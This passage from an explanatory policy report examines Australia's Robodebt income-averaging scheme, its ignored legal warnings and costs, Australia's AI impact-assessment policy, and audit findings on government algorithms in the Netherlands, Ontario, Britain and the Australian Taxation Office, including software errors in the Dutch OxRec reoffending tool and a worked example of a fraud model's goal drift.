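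A savings target does not measure whether debts are correct. If the department raises 1,000 debts of $2,000 each, it can report $2 million. If 600 of those people owed nothing, the true figure is $800,000, but only checking their payslips would show this. A wrong debt therefore counts as a success until the person who received it proves otherwise, which people who are ill, frightened or short of paperwork may never do. Amsterdam's pilot, by contrast, counted wrong flags against the model.

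Putting the estimated savings in the budget also made the scheme harder to stop, because ministers would have had to find the money elsewhere. Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023. In a preface reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), she described how far public servants would go "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". The commission devoted a chapter to the economic costs, including the "unreality" of the projected savings.

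A better measure would have been the money that people owed and repaid, minus the cost of recovering it. The department could have estimated this before launch from a sample of old cases with complete payslips. If three in ten debts calculated by averaging income were wrong, a random sample of 20 would have had a 99.9% chance of including at least one wrong debt.

### Seven warnings in five years

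Officials had plenty of evidence that something was wrong. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law and policy, had received legal advice on averaging before the scheme began.

| Date | Warning or check | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Social Services lawyers advise that averaging may not comply with the law | The proposal to Cabinet leaves out both averaging and the legal problem |
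| 2014 | An assistant director at Human Services objects to the lack of testing | The proposal goes ahead |
| Late 2016 | The public complains of wrong debts and questions the scheme's legality | Human Services pauses the scheme in January 2017, makes changes and resumes |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal members reject debts based on averaging | Human Services accepts the result in individual cases and keeps averaging in others |
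| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates | The Ombudsman finds the scheme consistent with the law |
| 2018 | The head of Human Services raises doubts about legality with its chief lawyer | The scheme continues |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that averaging does not comply with the law | The scheme stops soon afterwards |

*Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts the second warning, which came from Tenille Collins. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015, but a pilot can stop a scheme only if someone has decided which results would count as failure.

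Tribunals could overturn individual debts but could not stop the government from using income averaging to calculate them. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, since an appeal would have risked a binding judgment. The tribunal did not publish decisions at Carney's level, so other recipients had little chance of hearing about a ruling that would have helped them. A rule suspending the scheme once a set share of debts had been overturned on appeal would have given these decisions a wider effect.

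The Ombudsman came closest to an independent check, but relied on the departments for evidence. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. According to the royal commission, officials had claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions to the lawyers that would have shown this was false. The anti-corruption commission also found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials as they prepared the Cabinet submission. It made both findings of corrupt conduct on the balance of probabilities, cleared the other four people of corruption, and concluded that it lacked enough admissible evidence for criminal charges.

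The people who had the legal advice on Robodebt could decide who else saw it, and an adverse opinion did not automatically halt the scheme. Better statistics would not have solved this part of the problem. Almost five years passed between the first legal warning and the one that ended the scheme.

### What people paid and what they got back

The government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023). That is an average of about $2,000 each. Other counts are higher, probably because they include people who were told they owed a debt but hadn't paid it. For example, Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026) says at least 450,000 people were wrongly assessed as owing money.

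In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero all debts based wholly or partly on income averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The settlement added $112 million in compensation to the refunds. The government agreed to pay another $475 million in September 2025, after evidence from the royal commission led to a new claim.

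Santow and Sacher (2026), of the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, put the cost to taxpayers of addressing the injustice at about $2 billion, more than the budget package was meant to save. Some of that was recipients' own money being refunded, so not all of it was a new loss. Neither the refunds nor the budget figures account for what the royal commission called the "consternation and suffering" of recipients and their families.

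### How Australia now rates the risk of AI

The federal government's AI policy took effect in September 2024, and a stricter second version followed on 15 December 2025. It binds most departments and agencies but exempts defence and the intelligence agencies. The duties have started in stages:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Name an official accountable for carrying out the policy | 30 November 2024 |
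| Publish an AI transparency statement | February 2025 |
| Set out a strategic position on AI | June 2026 |
| Assess new uses, name an owner for each one covered, and keep an internal register | 15 December 2026 |
| Check existing uses and apply the policy to them | 30 April 2027 |

The policy covers any AI that could cause more than insignificant harm, materially influences administrative decisions or uses personal data, among other criteria. For each such use, an agency must complete the government's impact assessment tool or an internal equivalent that is at least as strict. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) explains how to complete the tool.

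An assessing officer rates the likelihood and consequence of eight risks, including discrimination, harm to people, loss of privacy and damage to the government's reputation. In the matrix from the policy's earlier version, a likely risk with major consequences is rated high, and an unlikely one with minor consequences is rated low. The highest of the eight ratings becomes the overall rating, so a low privacy risk can't offset a high discrimination risk. Officers who are uncertain or disagree must choose the higher rating. Both rules are safer than Canada's, which add up points and tell teams to pick the lowest score when they don't know an answer.

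If all eight risks are low, the assessment can end there. Otherwise the officer must complete the full assessment, change the proposal until the risks are low, or drop it. A high-risk use also needs oversight by a board or senior executive and a review at least once a year.

The full assessment covers data, testing, pilots, monitoring and ways to challenge a decision. The guidance says "acceptance criteria" should be specific, objective and verifiable. For fairness, it recommends measurable thresholds and a process for fixing or disengaging a system that misses them. Most of the other governments' forms lack this combination of measure, pass mark and consequence. But Australian agencies need only "consider" setting acceptance criteria for testing, and they choose the numbers themselves.

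An approving officer signs the assessment. The policy also requires a named owner for each use, an improvement on the 2024 version, which made the accountable official responsible for the policy but not for individual systems. However, the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI impact assessment tool* allows the owner to also be the approving officer. An agency could therefore let the person responsible for a system's success approve the assessment of its risks.

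### At which step would averaging have failed?

Robodebt might have fallen outside the policy at the first question, whether the system is AI. The policy uses an international definition under which an AI system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Dividing by 26 involves no such inference, because people wrote the rule in advance. An agency may choose to apply the policy to other software, but a department that left averaging out of its Cabinet proposal seems unlikely to have done so.

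If the department had used the tool anyway, it should have noticed the legal problem when it reached the section on administrative decisions. Under the guidance, an agency generally needs express authority in legislation to automate a decision under an Act, and should get legal advice. Such advice existed in 2014 and was unfavourable. But under a later section, agencies are to summarise only the subject of any legal advice, because including its content could require the government to disclose it. An approving officer might therefore read "calculation of income under the Social Security Act" and not learn that the lawyers had objected. That officer should ask to see the advice before signing.

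The risk ratings would have depended on who filled them in. An assessor who expected thousands of wrong debts would rate the risk of harm as high, but one who believed that recipients would simply upload their payslips might call serious harm unlikely and its consequences minor, and could end up with a low rating. The eight categories do not include the risk that the decisions are unlawful.

An honest answer to the full assessment's question about why the chosen data are suitable would have exposed the flaw in averaging, because annual totals can't show what someone earned in a given fortnight. Testing would have exposed it too. Human Services could have taken 400 closed cases with complete payslips, calculated each debt from both averaged income and the payslips, and sent no letters if more than 2% of the alleged debts were too high by over $50. The alleged debt of the woman in the example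 was too high by $5,200.

The policy requires agencies to monitor whether a system is working as intended after launch. If the intention is to save $1.7 billion, a system that raises many wrong debts can appear to be working as intended. An agency must also report a high-risk use to the Digital Transformation Agency, but only after deciding to deploy it, and the policy gives the Digital Transformation Agency no explicit power to refuse. The rules would have given an honest official several good reasons to stop Robodebt, but would have done much less to restrain officials determined to go ahead.

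### A law that is still being drafted

The royal commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions that would apply whether or not the software counts as AI. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reported that the government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The government consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025. In July 2026 it gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework, but it has yet to introduce a bill.

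Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on automated decision-making on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to assess risks, explain automated decisions and let people override them in high-risk cases, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) and OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026). It would also prohibit unlawful automation. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

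Agencies have kept automating decisions in the meantime. Since November 2025, a mandatory tool has sorted older people into funding levels for aged care, and the human assessors who collected the data could not override it. The health department received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. That number is hard to interpret without the total number of decisions, but preventing assessors from correcting an obvious mistake is a serious fault at any error rate. Chaney says the government has since allowed corrections, but only where a result is "clearly incorrect".

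The government has also moved to restart some automated penalties for people who miss welfare obligations. It began suspending them more than two years ago because of IT errors and failures to apply social security policy properly. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reported in October that the employment department was promising IT changes and better staff training. Advocates objected that the government hadn't shown it had fixed the unlawful decisions. A published test could help settle that dispute. For example, the department could have independent reviewers check 500 simulated penalties and restart the system only if no more than five were wrong.

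### What agencies tell the public

Unlike Canada, Australia does not require agencies to publish their impact assessments. Agencies share their registers of AI uses with the Digital Transformation Agency every six months, and each publishes a short transparency statement on how it uses and oversees AI.

Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair (2026), in *AI Transparency in Practice*, tested whether people could find these statements and learn anything from them. In August 2025, six months after the deadline, they ran automated web searches and then checked the websites of 198 federal bodies. They later compared their results with the government's list. One member of the team read and coded the final 110 statements.

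| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Bodies possibly covered by the policy with no statement that the researchers could find | 30 |
| Statements saying the body doesn't use AI | 14 of 110 |
| Unclear whether the body uses AI | 5 of 110 |
| No mention of having appointed an accountable official | 11 of 110 |
| Repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording on effects on the public | 19 of 110 |
| Did not address human oversight | 14 of 110 |

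The government's list had 92 bodies, all marked as compliant. One of them, a preventive health agency, had stopped operating in 2014, and the researchers could find neither its website nor its statement. The 30 bodies with missing statements may not all be in breach. Johnson (2026), in *Public service struggles with AI transparency reporting*, notes that the Digital Transformation Agency considers some of them outside the policy's scope. The judgements about vague wording would also have been more reliable if a second person had coded the same statements.

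Weatherall and colleagues call one pattern "literal compliance". The Treasury, for example, followed the standard's wording when it ruled out any AI that people might deal with directly, or that might affect them significantly, "without human intervention". That wording doesn't distinguish between AI that never affects the public, AI that affects it only slightly, and AI that affects it greatly with an official involved, so a reader can't tell which of these describes the Treasury's AI. IP Australia more helpfully described a fully automated tool for checking trade marks.

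Agencies face no penalty under the policy or the standard for a missing or empty statement, and courts are reluctant to enforce government policies that are not law. Auditors can examine what an agency actually does, as they have at the Australian Taxation Office, but they reach only a few agencies a year. The Digital Transformation Agency has since published a central list of statements, as the researchers recommended, and now asks more directly in its *Standard for AI transparency statements* whether AI may significantly affect the public.

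Even a perfect statement could have left out Robodebt, because income averaging wasn't AI. The information commissioner's office examined the websites of 23 agencies authorised to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, and none had published a policy on how they did it. From 10 December 2026, a change to privacy law will require many agencies to include information about automated decisions in their privacy policies, whether or not the decisions involve AI.

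## What auditors find once AI systems are in use

Government auditors in several countries have started asking whether AI systems already in use actually work, and many agencies can't tell them. An agency's public statement that it uses AI, like those required in Australia, doesn't show whether the AI works.

This happens for three reasons. Some agencies never set a measurable goal. Others had a goal but tracked something easier to count, such as how many staff used a tool. In other cases the system, its data or its use changed while the criteria stayed the same. Only the second and third cases can be called goal drift, because in the first there was no measurable goal to drift from. The auditors don't use that term, and applying it to their findings takes some interpretation.

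### Unknown results in the Netherlands

The fullest figures are in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a report by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer). The court asked 70 central government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tried in the past five years. All of them replied, and together they listed 433 systems.

| Status | Systems | Share whose owners didn't know if they met expectations |
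|---|---|---|
| In use | 120 | 35% |
| Being tested | 167 | 72% |
| Ended | 141 | 17% |
| Unclear | 5 | Not given |

Organisations did not know the results of 42 AI systems already in use, which is harder to excuse than not knowing the results of experiments that are still running. One possible reason, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), is that organisations had not set goals in advance.

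Good results did not guarantee that a system stayed in use. Organisations had ended 82 systems that they said performed as expected or better. Most of the ended systems were experiments, which may have been due to end anyway, but some stopped because nobody had time to develop them further. Organisations also kept 42 systems in use without knowing whether they worked, so they can't have required good performance to keep them.

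Organisations had assessed the risks of only 132 of the 287 systems they were using or testing. They had not assessed 81, and they didn't know whether they had assessed the other 74. About a third of the systems they rated as high-risk had no assessment. Many organisations said that a full assessment took a lot of time and that they couldn't tell when it was good enough, a problem that participants in the Dutch rights-assessment pilots also had.

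The organisations reported all of this themselves, and the Court didn't check their answers. "Meeting expectations" could mean anything from a tested error rate to a manager's impression. The share of systems whose performance nobody has properly measured is therefore probably higher than 35%.

### Goals without numbers

Ontario's government aims to be the "most AI-enabled government in Canada". Its November 2024 AI strategy has four priorities, including better services and more AI skills among staff. The province's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, found that the strategy had no measurable outcomes, milestones or targets.

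The province asks for measures when a ministry proposes an individual project, and a steering committee reviews them before endorsing it. But the ministry in charge of AI had not decided who would track projects after endorsement, or when. A project could win support by promising to halve a waiting time, and nobody would be responsible for checking a year later whether it had.

Britain's National Audit Office had found a similar gap in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024). The government's draft strategy for public-sector AI had no implementation plan with performance metrics and did not settle who had overall responsibility for delivery. Only 37% of the 87 public bodies that answered the survey had deployed AI, typically for one or two uses, so the government still had time to set metrics before AI became widespread. Some departments also lacked the detailed cost data they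 would need as a baseline.

The Australian Taxation Office was in a better position, since it had largely defined the business problems its newer models were meant to solve. In May 2024 it was using 43 AI models it had built. But in February 2025 the Australian National Audit Office reported finding no evidence of ongoing performance monitoring for the 14 models deployed since July 2023. The tax office did some monitoring of its models for work-related expenses. Its reports did not include baselines, so they couldn't show what difference the models had made.

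The tax office's own rules also required models to have a data ethics assessment, but 74% of the models in use did not have a completed one. The auditors examined how the tax office managed its models and did not test the models' accuracy. Their office was still developing the skills for more technical audits. All 43 models may work well, but without regular monitoring the tax office would have had trouble noticing if one had stopped working properly.

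### Measuring what is easy to count

The widest comparison is the *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) from EUROSAI, the association of Europe's public audit offices. Offices in 12 countries, including France, Poland and Lithuania, used a shared list of questions to examine their governments' readiness for AI, and Israel's office combined the answers. Not every country answered every question, so some of the published percentages are based on only six governments.

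Seven of nine governments reported productivity gains, but only four of nine had a way to assess the results of AI projects. If these are the same nine governments, at least three reported gains they had no way to assess.

Six governments described the indicators they used. The published percentages correspond to these numbers:

| Indicator | Governments out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Productivity, workload and use of resources | 5 |
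| Adoption and amount of use | 3 |
| Users' satisfaction | 2 |
| Quality and speed of service | 2 |
| Technical readiness and running costs | 2 |
| Accuracy | 2 |
| Meeting schedules, lasting effects and reuse | 1 |
| Security | 1 |

Suppose a government approves a chatbot to give citizens correct answers sooner, but then measures only how much staff time it saves. The chatbot could score well by giving quick, wrong answers that nobody follows up. That would be goal drift, because an easy measure would have replaced the goal. If the government had approved the chatbot to save staff time, there would be no drift. EUROSAI's figures don't show what each project was approved for, so they make drift seem likely in some countries but don't prove that it happened in any of them.

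Copilot Chat, a Microsoft chatbot, is the only generative AI website approved for Ontario's civil servants. When they use it correctly, whatever they type stays within the government's secure environment. The ministry tracked how much staff used it, but set no target and didn't report the figures to senior officials. Between April and August 2025, unapproved sites made up 94% of staff use of popular generative AI websites. Staff visited about 400 AI-related sites in that period, and 244 of them scored five or less out of ten for security.

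Spence described the problem as an indicator without a target and recommended setting targets for the use of Copilot Chat. A target might have made someone act on the 6%, but use is a poor proxy for the ministry's goals of better services and safer data. Staff who ask Copilot Chat to reword their emails increase its use without necessarily improving a service, and they can still paste a confidential contract into another site. To check whether data is safe, the ministry would have to measure how much sensitive material staff upload to unapproved sites, and it had no controls for monitoring that. The problem also looks like an early form of goal drift, because the ministry was counting use instead of measuring progress toward its goals.

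### Borrowing a standard

When an agency hasn't set a pass mark, auditors have to find a standard elsewhere. Spence took her criteria from laws, policies, studies and best practice, and the ministry's senior managers acknowledged that they were suitable. An agency that has acknowledged the criteria can't easily object to them once it sees the results.

The Netherlands Court of Audit had to create a standard because the Dutch government had no basic requirements for algorithms. It consulted many government organisations and published a framework in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), it applied the framework to nine algorithms at nine organisations and found that three met all the requirements.

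| Algorithm | Main result |
|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Met all requirements |
| Matching traffic fines to vehicle owners | Met all requirements |
| Checking benefit payments | Met all requirements |
| Judging passport photographs | The agency could not verify for itself that the algorithm was correct |
| Migration directorate's algorithm | No agreement with the outside supplier on who was responsible for what |
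| Police forecasts of crime | No check for bias |
| Housing benefit, pandemic support for businesses, and state pensions (three algorithms) | Weak control over access to systems and data |

The auditors chose algorithms that posed risks and affected many people, so the failure of six out of nine is not an estimate of the failure rate across the whole government.

An audit against a borrowed standard can show that an agency lacks a check, but not what the check would have found. The auditors criticised the police for not checking their forecasts for bias. But according to the government's answer to questions from members of parliament, the auditors couldn't conclude whether the forecasts were discriminatory without examining the algorithm more deeply (Tweede Kamer, 2022). The government also argued that the risk of reinforcing any police bias was limited because the police's own activity did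 not determine the data. This argument is more convincing for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug dealing, which the forecasts also cover and police mostly find by looking for it.

### Re-running a risk score

Auditors can also test a system by running cases through it again and comparing the results with what they should have been. Canada's auditors did this simply, by asking the tax helpline questions they already knew the answers to. Dutch inspectors ran a more technical test on OxRec, a tool that estimates a person's chance of reoffending within two years. Probation officers use its estimate when advising courts.

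The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) compared the probation service's code with OxRec's published formulas and found three software errors, all present since the tool's launch in 2018. The worst was that the service had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people not in prison. The software also treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as not having been in prison, and it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.

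The method also had problems. Officers could not enter serious mental illness, so the software treated everyone as if they had none. It also gave everyone 30.75% of the points for having a migration background, regardless of their actual background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. An average like this may work for estimating risk across a population, but it is wrong for every individual.

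The inspectors then calculated the score for every possible combination of answers, with and without the errors. The table shows how often the risk category matched the one OxRec should have given.

| Category given | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The service therefore used the wrong category for general reoffending in about 21% of the simulated cases. The share of real people affected could be higher or lower, because some combinations of answers are much more common than others. The 21% is how often the faulty software gave a different category from the intended version. DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) reports that the system "gets it wrong 20% of the time", which readers could easily mistake for the share of wrong predictions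 about who will reoffend. The intended version makes wrong predictions too. When its developer tested OxRec on Dutch data, someone who later reoffended had about a 68% chance of scoring higher than someone who didn't, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The software was wrong from the first day, so most of this was not goal drift. The errors affected every prediction to some extent, so checking the software's results against a few hand-calculated cases before launch would very likely have revealed them. Drift may have added to the problem later. The Swedish data date from 2001 to 2009, and the service neither retrained the tool after launch nor had a clear policy for checking it regularly. If offenders or patterns of crime have changed since 2018, the predictions may have become worse, but nobody has measured by how much.

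### A fraud model with a steady hit rate

Re-running old cases won't reveal fraud that an agency has never investigated. Suppose a welfare agency receives 20,000 claims a month and uses a model to flag 1,000 of them. Investigators check only the flagged claims. The agency keeps the model as long as its hit rate, the share of flags that are correct, is at least 35%.

In the first year, nearly all fraud involves undeclared wages, and the model finds half of it. By the third year, claims with false addresses are just as common, and the model misses all of them.

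| Per month | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 800 | 1,600 |
| Claims flagged and checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 400 |
| **Hit rate** | **40%** | **40%** |
| Fraudulent claims missed | 400 | 1,200 |
| **Share of fraud found** | **50%** | **25%** |

The model meets its criterion every month, although it now finds only a quarter of the fraud. This is goal drift, because the agency approved the model to find fraud but kept the same criterion after the fraud changed. Retraining could make this worse. If the agency records every unflagged claim as honest, the new model will learn to classify claims with false addresses as honest.

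To notice the change, investigators have to check a random sample of unflagged claims. They should examine these as thoroughly as the flagged ones, preferably without knowing which are which. They already check 12,000 flagged claims a year, so checking 1,000 unflagged ones spread over the year would add about 8% to their workload.

In the first year they would expect to find about 21 fraudulent claims in this sample, and in the third year about 63. The third-year result can be scaled up to all 19,000 unflagged claims in a month:

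63 ÷ 1,000 × 19,000 ≈ 1,200 fraudulent claims missed

The 95% margin of error is about 290 claims, so the model is finding between 21% and 31% of the fraud. The agency could add a second criterion, that the model must find at least 40% of fraud or the agency must stop using it until it is rebuilt. The model would pass on the first-year sample, which would put the share found at between 41% and 63%, but would clearly fail on the third-year sample.

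Investigators need to sample from all unflagged claims, including those that look ordinary. They may prefer to check claims that scored just below the model's threshold, because they expect to find more fraud there, but that sample would miss most of a new type of fraud if the model gives it low scores.

More than 900 of the 1,000 people checked would have done nothing wrong. The agency can reduce the burden on them by starting with records it already holds and asking for bank statements only when something doesn't match. If an agency doesn't run such checks, an outside auditor could take one sample, but that wouldn't show whether the model has got better or worse.

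### How agencies responded

Most agencies accepted the findings. The steps below are mainly what they reported themselves.

| Agency | Action reported | Unfinished when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch probation service | Stopped using the risk tools; started on software fixes and missing privacy assessments | Study of variables that may discriminate |
| Australian Taxation Office | Named an accountable official for AI and set up a data governance committee during the audit | Monitoring of all its models, due by December 2026 |
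| Ontario's ministry | Blocked high-risk AI websites; created indicators for Copilot Chat | Clear action items for the AI strategy |

The Ontario ministry also reported that Copilot Chat had reached about 23,000 monthly users, out of roughly 55,000 staff. That may be progress, but it can't be compared with the earlier 6%, which was a share of use. All 23,000 people could open Copilot Chat once a month and do the rest of their work on another site. Spence has not verified the ministry's account.

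The Australian Taxation Office agreed to all seven recommendations from an audit of its AI governance, according to its *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI* (2025). The Australian National Audit Office's *Australian Taxation Office*, which outlines the audit programme for 2026–27, still lists IT and data governance among the tax office's main risks. Those risks cover much more than AI, so their inclusion is weak evidence about whether the tax office has carried out the recommendations.

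After the audit of nine Dutch government algorithms, the state secretary for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. But the auditors called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying", according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). By 2024 organisations were using the auditors' framework, among other tools, to assess their own AI, but the government still had no common method for weighing AI risks.

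The probation service made the biggest change. The inspectors had thought it logical to suspend OxRec if the service couldn't fix the errors quickly, although the service had warned that this would seriously disrupt its work. DutchNews.nl reported that officers had been using the tool in about 44,000 cases a year. The service's director thought it very unlikely that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences. The inspectors did not examine how OxRec had affected advice or court decisions, so their findings neither support nor contradict her. The government told parliament that using neighbourhood and income to distinguish between people can be justified under strict conditions (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

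Stopping a system also has drawbacks. When the Dutch Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Probation officers now have to judge the risk of reoffending without OxRec, a tool their own organisation had strongly promoted. They had heard on an internal podcast that their judgement without it was no better than tossing a coin. The probation service could test that claim by having officers assess a random sample of old cases without the tool, then comparing their assessments with who went on to reoffend. The results would also provide a baseline for judging any replacement.
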